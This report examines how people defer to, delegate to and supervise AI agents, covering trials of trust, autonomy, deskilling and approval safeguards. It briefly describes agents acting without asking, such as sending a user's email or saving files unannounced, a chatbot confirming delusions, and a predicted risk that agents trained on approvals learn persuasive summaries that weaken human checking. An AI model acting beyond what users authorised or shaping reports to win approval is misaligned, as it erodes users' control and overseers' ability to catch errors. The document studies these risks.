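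A trial with American doctors suggests that this reluctance can hurt performance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those who had it scored 76% and those who didn't scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors who had the model may have gained so little from it because they rejected its advice or didn't know how to ask for it.

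People may also distrust an answer just because a machine wrote it. Li and Aral presented the same text to some participants as AI output and to others as ordinary search results, and people trusted it less when they believed AI had produced it. But participants who frequently used AI trusted it more than those who rarely did, so this distrust may fade as people get used to AI.

### Planning with AI and paying without it

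Outside the laboratory, people can also choose not to ask an AI. The high rates at which people followed the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments describe only those who had decided to ask it. Participants did not consult it on nearly half of the puzzles, although it was free and on the same screen. In one experiment, 170 of 485 people used it once or never.

Surveys suggest that people are more cautious about letting AI act than about letting it help. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that nearly three-quarters of American adults would let AI assist them at least a little with everyday tasks. By contrast, only about a fifth of respondents in the academic survey by Wheeler and colleagues wanted an AI to do all of a travel task. Neither survey shows how many people would let an agent pay, because that is a separate decision from whether to hand over a task.

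The tiny share of hotel bookings that travellers make through AI tools is weak evidence that people rarely defer to AI. Few travellers have access to an agent that can pay for a hotel, so the figure mostly reflects which tools are available. It also leaves out everyone who chose a hotel on a chatbot's advice and then booked it on an ordinary website.

That omission matters because people can defer to an agent without letting it spend their money. A traveller who asks a chatbot for the best hotel in Lisbon and then books it themselves has kept control of the payment but left the choice to the chatbot. Reluctance to let AI pay protects people from unwanted charges and from some mistakes, such as a room booked in the wrong city, but it does little to protect them from ending up in a hotel that doesn't suit them.

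### From the laboratory to a real trip

The chatbots in these experiments made far more mistakes than a good product does on similar questions. Half of the recommendations in the doctors' trials were wrong, as were about half of the answers in the puzzle experiments. If a doctor loses 28 points on each case with a wrong recommendation, and one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the average loss is 1.4 points per case. The first of the doctors' trials also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it measured the harm from errors but not whether the doctors would have done better without the tool.

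This estimate assumes that people catch rare errors as often as frequent ones. The older research on automation suggests that they catch rare errors less often, so each error could do more harm in practice as errors become rarer.

Participants also had less at stake than someone spending 1,200 euros on a holiday. Many of the students took part for course credit, and the best-paid puzzle solvers earned 20 cents for each right answer plus a lottery entry. People probably check more carefully when their own money is involved. Jones and colleagues also told participants not to look anything up, whereas a traveller can read reviews or phone the hotel.

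Travellers, however, get much worse feedback than the students who learned the right answer after every conversation. A traveller finds out that their hotel room was noisy, but not that a quieter one cost the same. People who used the weaker agent in Project Deal got worse prices without seeming to notice. If people need prompt and clear feedback to learn when to distrust an AI, they will learn slowly from using one to plan holidays.

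Most of the models in these experiments are now old. Those that Steyvers and colleagues tested got between 50% and 63% of the selected questions right, whereas the best current models rarely get easy factual questions wrong. On those, someone who overrules a current model on a hunch will usually be making a mistake. The improvement doesn't automatically carry over to choosing a hotel, because the traveller knows things that the model doesn't, and a better model may also argue more convincingly for the wrong hotel.

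None of these experiments tested delegation. Participants always saw the advice and gave the final answer themselves, so they had a chance to question any wrong advice, even if they often didn't know enough to correct it. Someone whose agent books a hotel without checking with them doesn't get that chance.

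## What does a person give up even when the agent chooses well?

If an agent books exactly the trip to Lisbon that its user would have chosen after a week of comparing hotels, the user saves a week. But they didn't make the decision, they got no practice at planning, and they missed the pleasure of planning if they enjoy it. A better agent won't prevent these losses and may increase them, because people will probably hand over more decisions to an agent that decides well.

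### Does delegating express autonomy or erode it?

Philosophers use "agency" to mean a person's capacity to set aims and act on them. Autonomy also requires living by values that the person accepts on reflection, rather than values that someone else has imposed.

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as a capacity for reflection. On that view, a person can be fully autonomous if they think about which decisions to make themselves and hand over the rest. Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang, so they were carrying out his own plan when they ignored him. Someone who lets an agent compare hotels because they would rather spend the evening with their children is also acting on their own values.

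John Stuart Mill gave the best-known argument on the other side in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that people exercise their judgement only by making choices, and that judgement, like muscle, improves only with use. Someone who lets others choose their way of life may be comfortable but will become less capable of choosing. Mill was worried about people who let custom decide how they live, which is a much bigger decision than letting an agent choose a hotel.

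Dworkin and Mill could both be right, because Dworkin's argument is about the decision to delegate and Mill's is about the effect of delegating often. A person could make a hundred sensible decisions to delegate and still end up worse at deciding. Experiments can test whether that happens.

Dworkin's argument also covers only the decisions that people know they are delegating. Someone who asks an agent to book a trip may not realise that it will also decide whether an hour of their holiday is worth 62.50 euros. The argument is more convincing when people can take the decision back. Mill thought that nobody could freely sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom meant to justify it. It is easier to stop using an agent, unless the user has forgotten how to do the task without it.

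### What people will pay to keep a decision

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) tested whether people value control for its own sake or only for its results. The experiment put people in pairs and gave one member, the principal, the right to choose a project that affected what both earned. The principal could hand this right to the other person, but had to state the minimum effort from that person that would make this worthwhile. More effort made the project more likely to succeed. At exactly that minimum, the principal should have been equally happy to keep the right or give it up.

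Each arrangement was in effect a lottery, with some chance of the principal earning one sum and some chance of earning another. The researchers later offered principals the same lotteries with no decision attached and asked what guaranteed sum each was worth to them. On average, principals put a value about 17% higher on the lotteries that came from giving up the right to decide than on those that came from keeping it. They had demanded extra money to give up the decision, even though the decision affected only money.

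If a traveller with the same attitude would value their own choice of hotel at 100 euros, they would let an agent choose only if its choice were worth about 117 euros to them. David Owens and colleagues found a similar preference in another experiment in 2014. People gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings so that their pay would depend on their own quiz answers instead of a partner's. Neither experiment involved a machine, and the decisions took only minutes. Planning a trip can take several evenings, so someone who values control quite highly can still sensibly delegate it to save time.

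Control can also be a burden. In 2009 Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar compared American and French parents whose newborns had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had made that decision themselves, while doctors had made it for the French parents, and the American parents felt worse about it afterwards. Choosing a hotel for eight relatives is far less painful, but a person may still be glad to leave it to an agent.

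### Regret about a job done well

People who willingly delegate a task may still object to how much the agent does. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages from the user's computer. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
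|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student, and all 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task. One admitted telling the agent to send it, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when users regret an action they didn't authorise, even if the agent carried it out well.

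The email is an imperfect example because the students also rated it the least successful task, so some of their distrust may reflect the quality of the writing. The schedule is a better example because students rated it a success, but 8 of the 20 were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file on the computer without telling them. The researchers identified regret from students' written comments and didn't ask them to rate it, so the study didn't measure how strong it was.

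The students were much more relaxed about the internships, although comparing job offers takes more judgement than any of the other tasks. This partly makes sense, since the offers were invented and a recommendation isn't binding. But it also suggests that people care more about keeping control of actions others can see than about weighing the options themselves.

### Handing over judgement in conversation

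Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Another copy of Claude rated that potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

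Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe cases of people handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer still, though each kind appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. So many people use chatbots that even low rates can mean many cases. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would include a severe case of the most common kind.

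About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked dozens of times what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the answers word for word. In about one conversation in 5,600, a user's comments indicated that they had acted against their values. People who had sent messages Claude drafted said things like "it wasn't me".

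This is probably an undercount, because most people who regret a message won't go back and tell the chatbot. The ratings are also rough. They fell within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The two lead researchers worked at Anthropic, so they were assessing their employer's product.

Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential. They may have liked the flattery or simply wanted someone to tell them what to do. Either way, a company that trains its agent on users' immediate ratings could make it encourage people to defer.

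The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also covers risks to human autonomy. It describes early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias.

Sharma and colleagues don't count deferring as disempowering if the result fits the person's values, so by their definition the traveller who gets exactly the right hotel has lost nothing. The people who demanded an extra 17% to give up a decision would presumably disagree. The definition seems about right for a hotel, but it is harder to accept for a message to a partner, who may care a great deal about who wrote it even if every word is true.

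### Whether existing skills fade

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021. The clinics used AI in only some examinations, so the researchers could compare how well doctors did without it before and after the clinics introduced it.

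The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When they worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards (95% confidence interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less attentive when it is off.

There are other possible explanations, because this wasn't a randomised comparison. Poland suspended its screening programme partway through, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. Perhaps the doctors' detection fell by more than the AI could make up for, or perhaps the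 later patients had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but couldn't rule out other differences. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skills to AI, and newer results are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but showed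 no clear lasting gain or loss. These results can't rule out a small loss of skill, but the experienced doctors probably didn't have a drop as large as the one in Poland. That comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths.

Timing may explain the difference, since the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the Polish drop was real, it may have been a temporary lapse in attention that ends once doctors know they are on their own. According to Pedersen and colleagues, doctors in another study maintained their unaided detection rates over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, calls its evidence "a reassuring signal".

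Little of this applies to planning trips. A doctor who has done thousands of colonoscopies has a practised skill, while most people plan a holiday once or twice a year and have much less skill to lose. The studies are more relevant to someone who reads research for a living and starts using a research agent for most of it. They might read less attentively when working without the agent, though nobody has tested this with before-and-after records like those used for colonoscopies.

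### Whether people learn new skills

The evidence is stronger that delegating a task prevents people from learning it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a set of programming tools they had never used. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

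The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people who worked alone had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI didn't save a clear amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone with AI completed the second task within the 35-minute limit, while 4 of the 26 people without it did not.

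Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people had it write all the code, finished in about 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts, wrote the code themselves in about 22 minutes and scored 65%, nearly as high as the group without AI. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners to begin with. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure how much people remembered later.

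Other studies have found similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help cost them less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records suggested heavier AI use tended to improve more slowly, but those linked to elite competition teams did not. The paper suggests that elite competitors use AI to add to their practice, while others use it to replace practice.

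*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that AI often improves people's work while they have it and leaves their unaided ability unchanged or lower. It adds that this doesn't prove AI is eroding learning across society, because experiments are small and the large records of AI use don't measure what people learn. *PAUSE* (2026) describes what may be the closest thing to a large-scale test, an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI can answer, and they later did worse on supervised tests of retention.

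These findings apply more directly to research agents than to travel agents. A student who has an agent read and summarise 40 studies gets a report but little practice at noticing that a trial recruited healthy people or stopped after three months, so they will find it harder to judge the next report. Someone who has an agent plan a trip to Lisbon may learn less about its neighbourhoods, but they can learn about them during the trip.

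### What an essay study found in people's brains

The most famous study of this subject is also one of the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 54 people write essays while electrodes recorded their brain activity. For three sessions, one group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and a third used no tool. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tool wrote with it.

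The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them. Their results didn't fully recover when they wrote without ChatGPT. The researchers called this "cognitive debt".

In *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise serious objections to the essay study. They calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to detect effects of a typical size reliably. The study's researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without explaining clearly how they allowed for chance findings. They also counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another, so a low count doesn't establish that a group's brains were less active overall. The essay study's paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted its essays better in the last session.

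The findings about memory and ownership are easier to believe but less alarming. People who let ChatGPT write part of an essay are right to feel less ownership of that part, and naturally find it harder to quote, because they didn't write it. The search engine group quoted its essays about as well as the group with no tool, which suggests that using a tool isn't harmful in itself. A traveller who relies on an agent might similarly arrive in Lisbon without remembering what it booked, but a printed itinerary would solve that.

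### When doing it oneself is the point

Some activities, such as running a marathon, are worth doing yourself even if a machine would do them better. Robert Nozick made the general point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, partly because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them.

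People also value what they have made more than others do. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely had people fold paper frogs and cranes, then asked how much they would pay to keep them. The folders offered an average of 23 cents for their own work, while other people offered 5 cents for the same objects. A traveller may be fonder of a restaurant they found than of an equally good one that an agent booked. But the result could equally mean that people overrate their own amateurish efforts, so it is awkward evidence for doing things oneself.

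Part of the pleasure of a holiday comes before it starts. Jeroen Nawijn and colleagues surveyed 1,530 Dutch adults in 2010 and found that people with a trip coming up were happier than people without one, but that after the trip most were no happier than people who hadn't travelled. An agent needn't take away the pleasure of anticipation, since people can look forward to a trip they didn't plan. But someone who has spent an evening reading about a city's tram routes and custard tarts has more specific things to look forward to.

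The loss is greatest when other people care who did the choosing. A couple might not mind an agent picking their airport hotel, but one of them might mind learning that it had picked their anniversary dinner. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less automation. Many others dislike planning and lose nothing in this respect by handing it over.

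### Calculators, maps and hired experts

People have always given up skills for tools, and have mostly been right to do so. Alfred North Whitehead argued in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. A person who had to work out every sum by hand and find every street from memory would have little attention left for anything else.

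Calculators are an encouraging precedent. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of their use in schools. Students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average students often improved them. But ten-year-olds, who were still learning basic arithmetic, lost skill when they used calculators for long periods. As with programmers, the tool did the most harm to people who hadn't yet learned the skill.

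Satellite navigation probably makes people worse at finding their own way. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 drivers in 2020 and found that those who had relied on it more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. They retested 13 of the drivers about three years later, and the heavier users had declined more. Yet few of those drivers would want to go back to paper maps, and it isn't obvious that they should. Sharma and colleagues take the same view of sailors who can no longer steer by the stars, arguing that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values, or act on those values.

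A rough calculation supports letting an agent book trips, even if the user loses the skill. Suppose the agent saves five hours per trip but is unavailable for one trip in 20, and the user, being out of practice, takes three hours longer to plan that one. Over 20 trips, the user saves 95 hours and loses 3. The result is different for a skill that people need every time they use the agent. Someone who can't tell a strong study from a weak one is at a disadvantage with every research report they read, including the ones the agent gets right.

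An agent also takes over more than a calculator does, because it chooses what to calculate, such as whether to minimise the price or the travel time. Human experts are a better comparison. People let architects, doctors and travel agents make such choices, and few would say that a patient who follows a good doctor's advice has lost their autonomy. But most people consult these experts occasionally, about subjects they could never master. An agent is available all day for decisions that people used to make themselves, including what to cook and how to answer a friend, so the habit that worried Mill could form much more easily.

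Saving time is another reason to delegate. In 2017 Ashley Whillans and colleagues gave 60 working adults in Canada 40 dollars on each of two weekends, to spend once on saving time and once on a material purchase. They were happier after spending the money to save time. The finding applies best to chores. Some travellers, for example, find comparing fares a chore but enjoy choosing restaurants, so they can leave the fares to an agent and spend the evening on the restaurants.

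## Does asking for approval keep the user in charge?

The usual safeguard for an agent that can spend money or send messages is to require the user's approval before it acts. The agent does the work and the user is meant to make the decision, but the user stays in charge only if they can tell a good proposal from a bad one in the few seconds they are likely to spend on it.

### What a user needs to know before saying yes

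When an agent asks a user to approve one hotel at one price, the user can notice that the hotel is in the wrong city but cannot judge whether it is a good choice. For that, they would need to know what else was available, which filters the agent applied, what it assumed about them, and how often it gets such choices wrong. They also need to know what happens if they refuse. If refusing means another ten minutes of searching and perhaps a higher price, people will tend to approve anything that looks acceptable.

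### An old problem in control rooms

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described a similar difficulty in chemical plants and other automated industries. She noticed that engineers automated whatever they could and left people to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. She argued that these tasks are much harder than they sound.

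After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep paying attention to a display on which little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills and knowledge also fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years only watching may be clumsy in an emergency. And people need time to understand what an industrial plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

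Bainbridge argued that if a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person can't check whether each decision is correct, only whether it seems acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". She also thought the operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would get so little practice at stepping in.

People who no longer do a task themselves lose track of what is happening and struggle to take over when the automation fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. One proposed answer is to automate only part of the task, which *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses as a way to keep operators involved.

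Not all of this applies equally to AI agents. Few travellers will watch an agent for half an hour, so the limit on attention matters less to them. A traveller also usually has until the evening to decide on a hotel, while a plant operator may have only seconds to act. But a user who comes back after 20 minutes still knows little about what the agent has done.

### When people could edit the plan

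*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people improves an agent's work and helps them judge when to trust it. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks. The agent first wrote a numbered plan, then carried it out one action at a time. One group could edit the plan before it ran. Another could approve each action, ask for a different one or choose the action themselves. A third could do both, and a fourth had to accept whatever the agent did. The table gives the share of tasks that ended with the correct result.

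| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Could edit the plan | Could change actions | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | Good | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flight to Amsterdam | Good | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
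| A week in Japan | Good | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so its error rates are history. What people did about the errors is still informative.

Participants corrected some of the agent's mistakes. The plan for the currency exchanges put both transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always skipped one. Participants who could edit the plan could split the step in two, and a few did. For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking each action raised the success rate from about 5% to over 20%, but more than three-quarters of the participants who could correct the trip still got a wrong result.

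People also made a flawless plan worse. In the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but had no control over the actions that followed. An unreliable checker makes a reliable machine worse, as expected from the break-even calculation for checking. Across all six tasks, the differences between the four groups' averages could have been due to chance.

Taking part didn't help people judge when to trust the agent either. After each stage, He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted it to lead to a correct outcome. They counted an answer as well calibrated if the person trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. People were right about 50% of the time in every group, no better than chance. They were right about 65% of the time when judging the finished work, again with no clear difference between groups. People who took part reported more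 mental effort and less confidence.

The measure for plans is rough because a plan's rating didn't always match its results. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but it produced the right result 78% of the time when left alone, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for Japan counted as good but nearly always led to the wrong trip. The currency exchange plan is the clearest evidence of misplaced trust. It never produced the right result when left alone, yet 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it. One participant explained, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

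The money in these tasks was imaginary, and participants earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan or correct result. People might read a plan more carefully before spending their own money, but they would still have to notice that a tidy list had two transactions in one step.

### Errors that look like success

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people check an agent's finished work. One of the researchers, Pattie Maes, was designing agents with approval steps in the 1990s. In the study, 36 people who knew Python completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed an automatic check, with a message describing the fault. In the other two, it contained a defect that the check missed. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

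People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. The automatic check probably reassured them, as a booking reference might reassure a traveller, but it showed only that the code ran and performed its basic functions.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time went on the repair itself, so five more minutes of looking would not necessarily have been enough. Knowing the subject also seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. If the same is true of travel, someone who knows Lisbon will check an agent's choice of hotel there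 better than someone who has used agents for years but never visited the city.

Encouragingly, people fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after Dissanayake and colleagues had shown them how their first three solutions had done. Everyone got this feedback, so practice rather than the feedback might explain the gain.

### How approval becomes automatic

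Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

That is believable, but the 93% doesn't prove it. If 93% of the proposed actions were fine, a perfectly careful user would also accept 93% of them. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to know whether the 7% that people rejected were the ones they should have rejected.

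Users can also tell Claude Code to stop asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

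Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but the figures don't show whether people supervised the agent more or less overall. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they have less need to interrupt. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. And Anthropic sells the tool, so it benefits if people are comfortable giving the agent more freedom.

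To step in, the user also has to see what the agent is doing. A programmer may have the code open and know how it should behave, but someone who has closed the travel app can't interrupt a search that has just dropped every hotel they would have liked. Most travellers also won't have 750 sessions to form a habit, so if they get tired of approving, it will more likely happen within a single trip, when the agent asks about the flight, the seats, the luggage, the hotel and the transfer.

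### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem will grow as people use agents more. Agents make mistakes that testing can't fully predict, so somebody has to supervise them as they work. Supervising well takes attention, knowledge of the task and an understanding of what the agent is doing. Mitchell et al. argue that prolonged use of AI weakens all three in the person supervising.

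They add that if a company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people will approve. People would then check even less.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that people often supervise agents badly, which the hidden defects show directly. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), for which Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced software developers. Some treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The interviews don't show how much harm these habits did. Dhanorkar and Passi also found developers supervising in advance, by setting limits and working on the plan with the agent, so supervision isn't limited to approval at the end.

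The evidence that using AI weakens people's abilities is mixed. People learn a new skill less well when AI does the work, but colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether doctors lose skills they already have. Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings from the essay study, which are too weak to add much support.

The central claim, that supervising agents itself causes the damage, rests mostly on analogy with pilots and plant operators. A direct test would follow people who supervise agents for several months and measure whether they catch fewer planted errors than at the start. The studies behind the argument mostly measure other things, such as what people learn when AI helps them. In a group of 36, people who used agents often were neither better nor worse at catching the hidden defects. That result gives no sign of damage, but a group that small could easily fail to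 show it.

The feedback loop is a prediction. The thumbs-up ratings in the study of conversations with Claude give it some indirect support, but they don't show that training on approvals has produced agents that are harder to supervise.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The evidence partly supports both sides. The students who argued with a chatbot learned to distrust a bad one if they got feedback, so people probably can adapt to agents whose mistakes come to light quickly, as when code crashes. They may not adapt as well when mistakes are harder to notice, as when an agent books a slightly unsuitable hotel.

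Another objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller records of what the agent did, will be enough to keep the user in charge. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they reply that a tired person won't read explanations, and that explanations can be wrong. They also point out that no display can make up for too many approvals in a working day.

The remaining objection is that people will no longer need to supervise models as they become better aligned, meaning more reliable at doing what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown that models can become reliable enough to go unsupervised, and that some failures are unavoidable because users want conflicting things. They also argue that training models on people's preferences, a common way to align them, favours fluent and agreeable answers that make users less sceptical.

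For routine tasks, this objection is stronger than they allow. As agents improve, there are fewer errors to catch, and the alarms show how people can spoil good work by checking it. But even an agent that wanted only its user's happiness might not know that the user sleeps lightly. It would have to ask about this, and asking for permission is a poor substitute for that question.

### Which safeguards have helped

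The most obvious remedy is to have the AI explain its advice, but the results have been disappointing. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify product reviews and answer law school entrance exam questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations improved it no more than showing how confident the AI was. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

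Showing people what an agent did has had similar results. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates websites. The standard display listed every step, and people found it long and tiresome. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though people could read everything the agent had done.

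Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. With only 12 people, the test could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. A drawback of the display was that people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's method looked reasonable.

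Making people think before they see the advice has worked better. Also in 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to give their own answer first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it. These extra steps made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, though they still followed some. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy thinking hard.

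Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to reduce overreliance. A company that judges its product by user satisfaction may therefore mistake an effective safeguard for a flaw. Such safeguards are also hard to apply to delegation, since a traveller who has to pick a hotel before seeing the agent's choice has done the work they wanted to avoid. Before the search, a lighter version would ask the traveller to decide only what matters, such as whether they would pay 30 euros more a night for a quiet room.

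People don't dislike every safeguard. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The agent asked them to check its work either only at the end or also at points along the way. The researchers chose these points with a formula that minimises the expected total time, based on how likely each step is to fail and how long it takes to check, find an error and redo the work.

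Checking partway through a task saves time by catching errors early. Suppose a task has eight steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent makes a mistake in step 2 that spoils everything after it. If the user checks only at the end, the agent does eight steps and then redoes seven, which takes 300 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent does four steps, redoes three and then does the last four, which takes 220 seconds. If the mistake is in step 8, the extra check saves no time.

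In the experiment, checking along the way cut the average time from about 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, compared with a single check at the end. It saved about 29% when the error came early, but late errors took slightly longer to fix. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the extra checks, perhaps because they could see the benefit, whereas someone who has to answer before seeing advice notices only the delay.

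Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference, not whether people missed fewer errors. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A traveller whose agent is usually right would benefit less from the same checks and might stop reading them.

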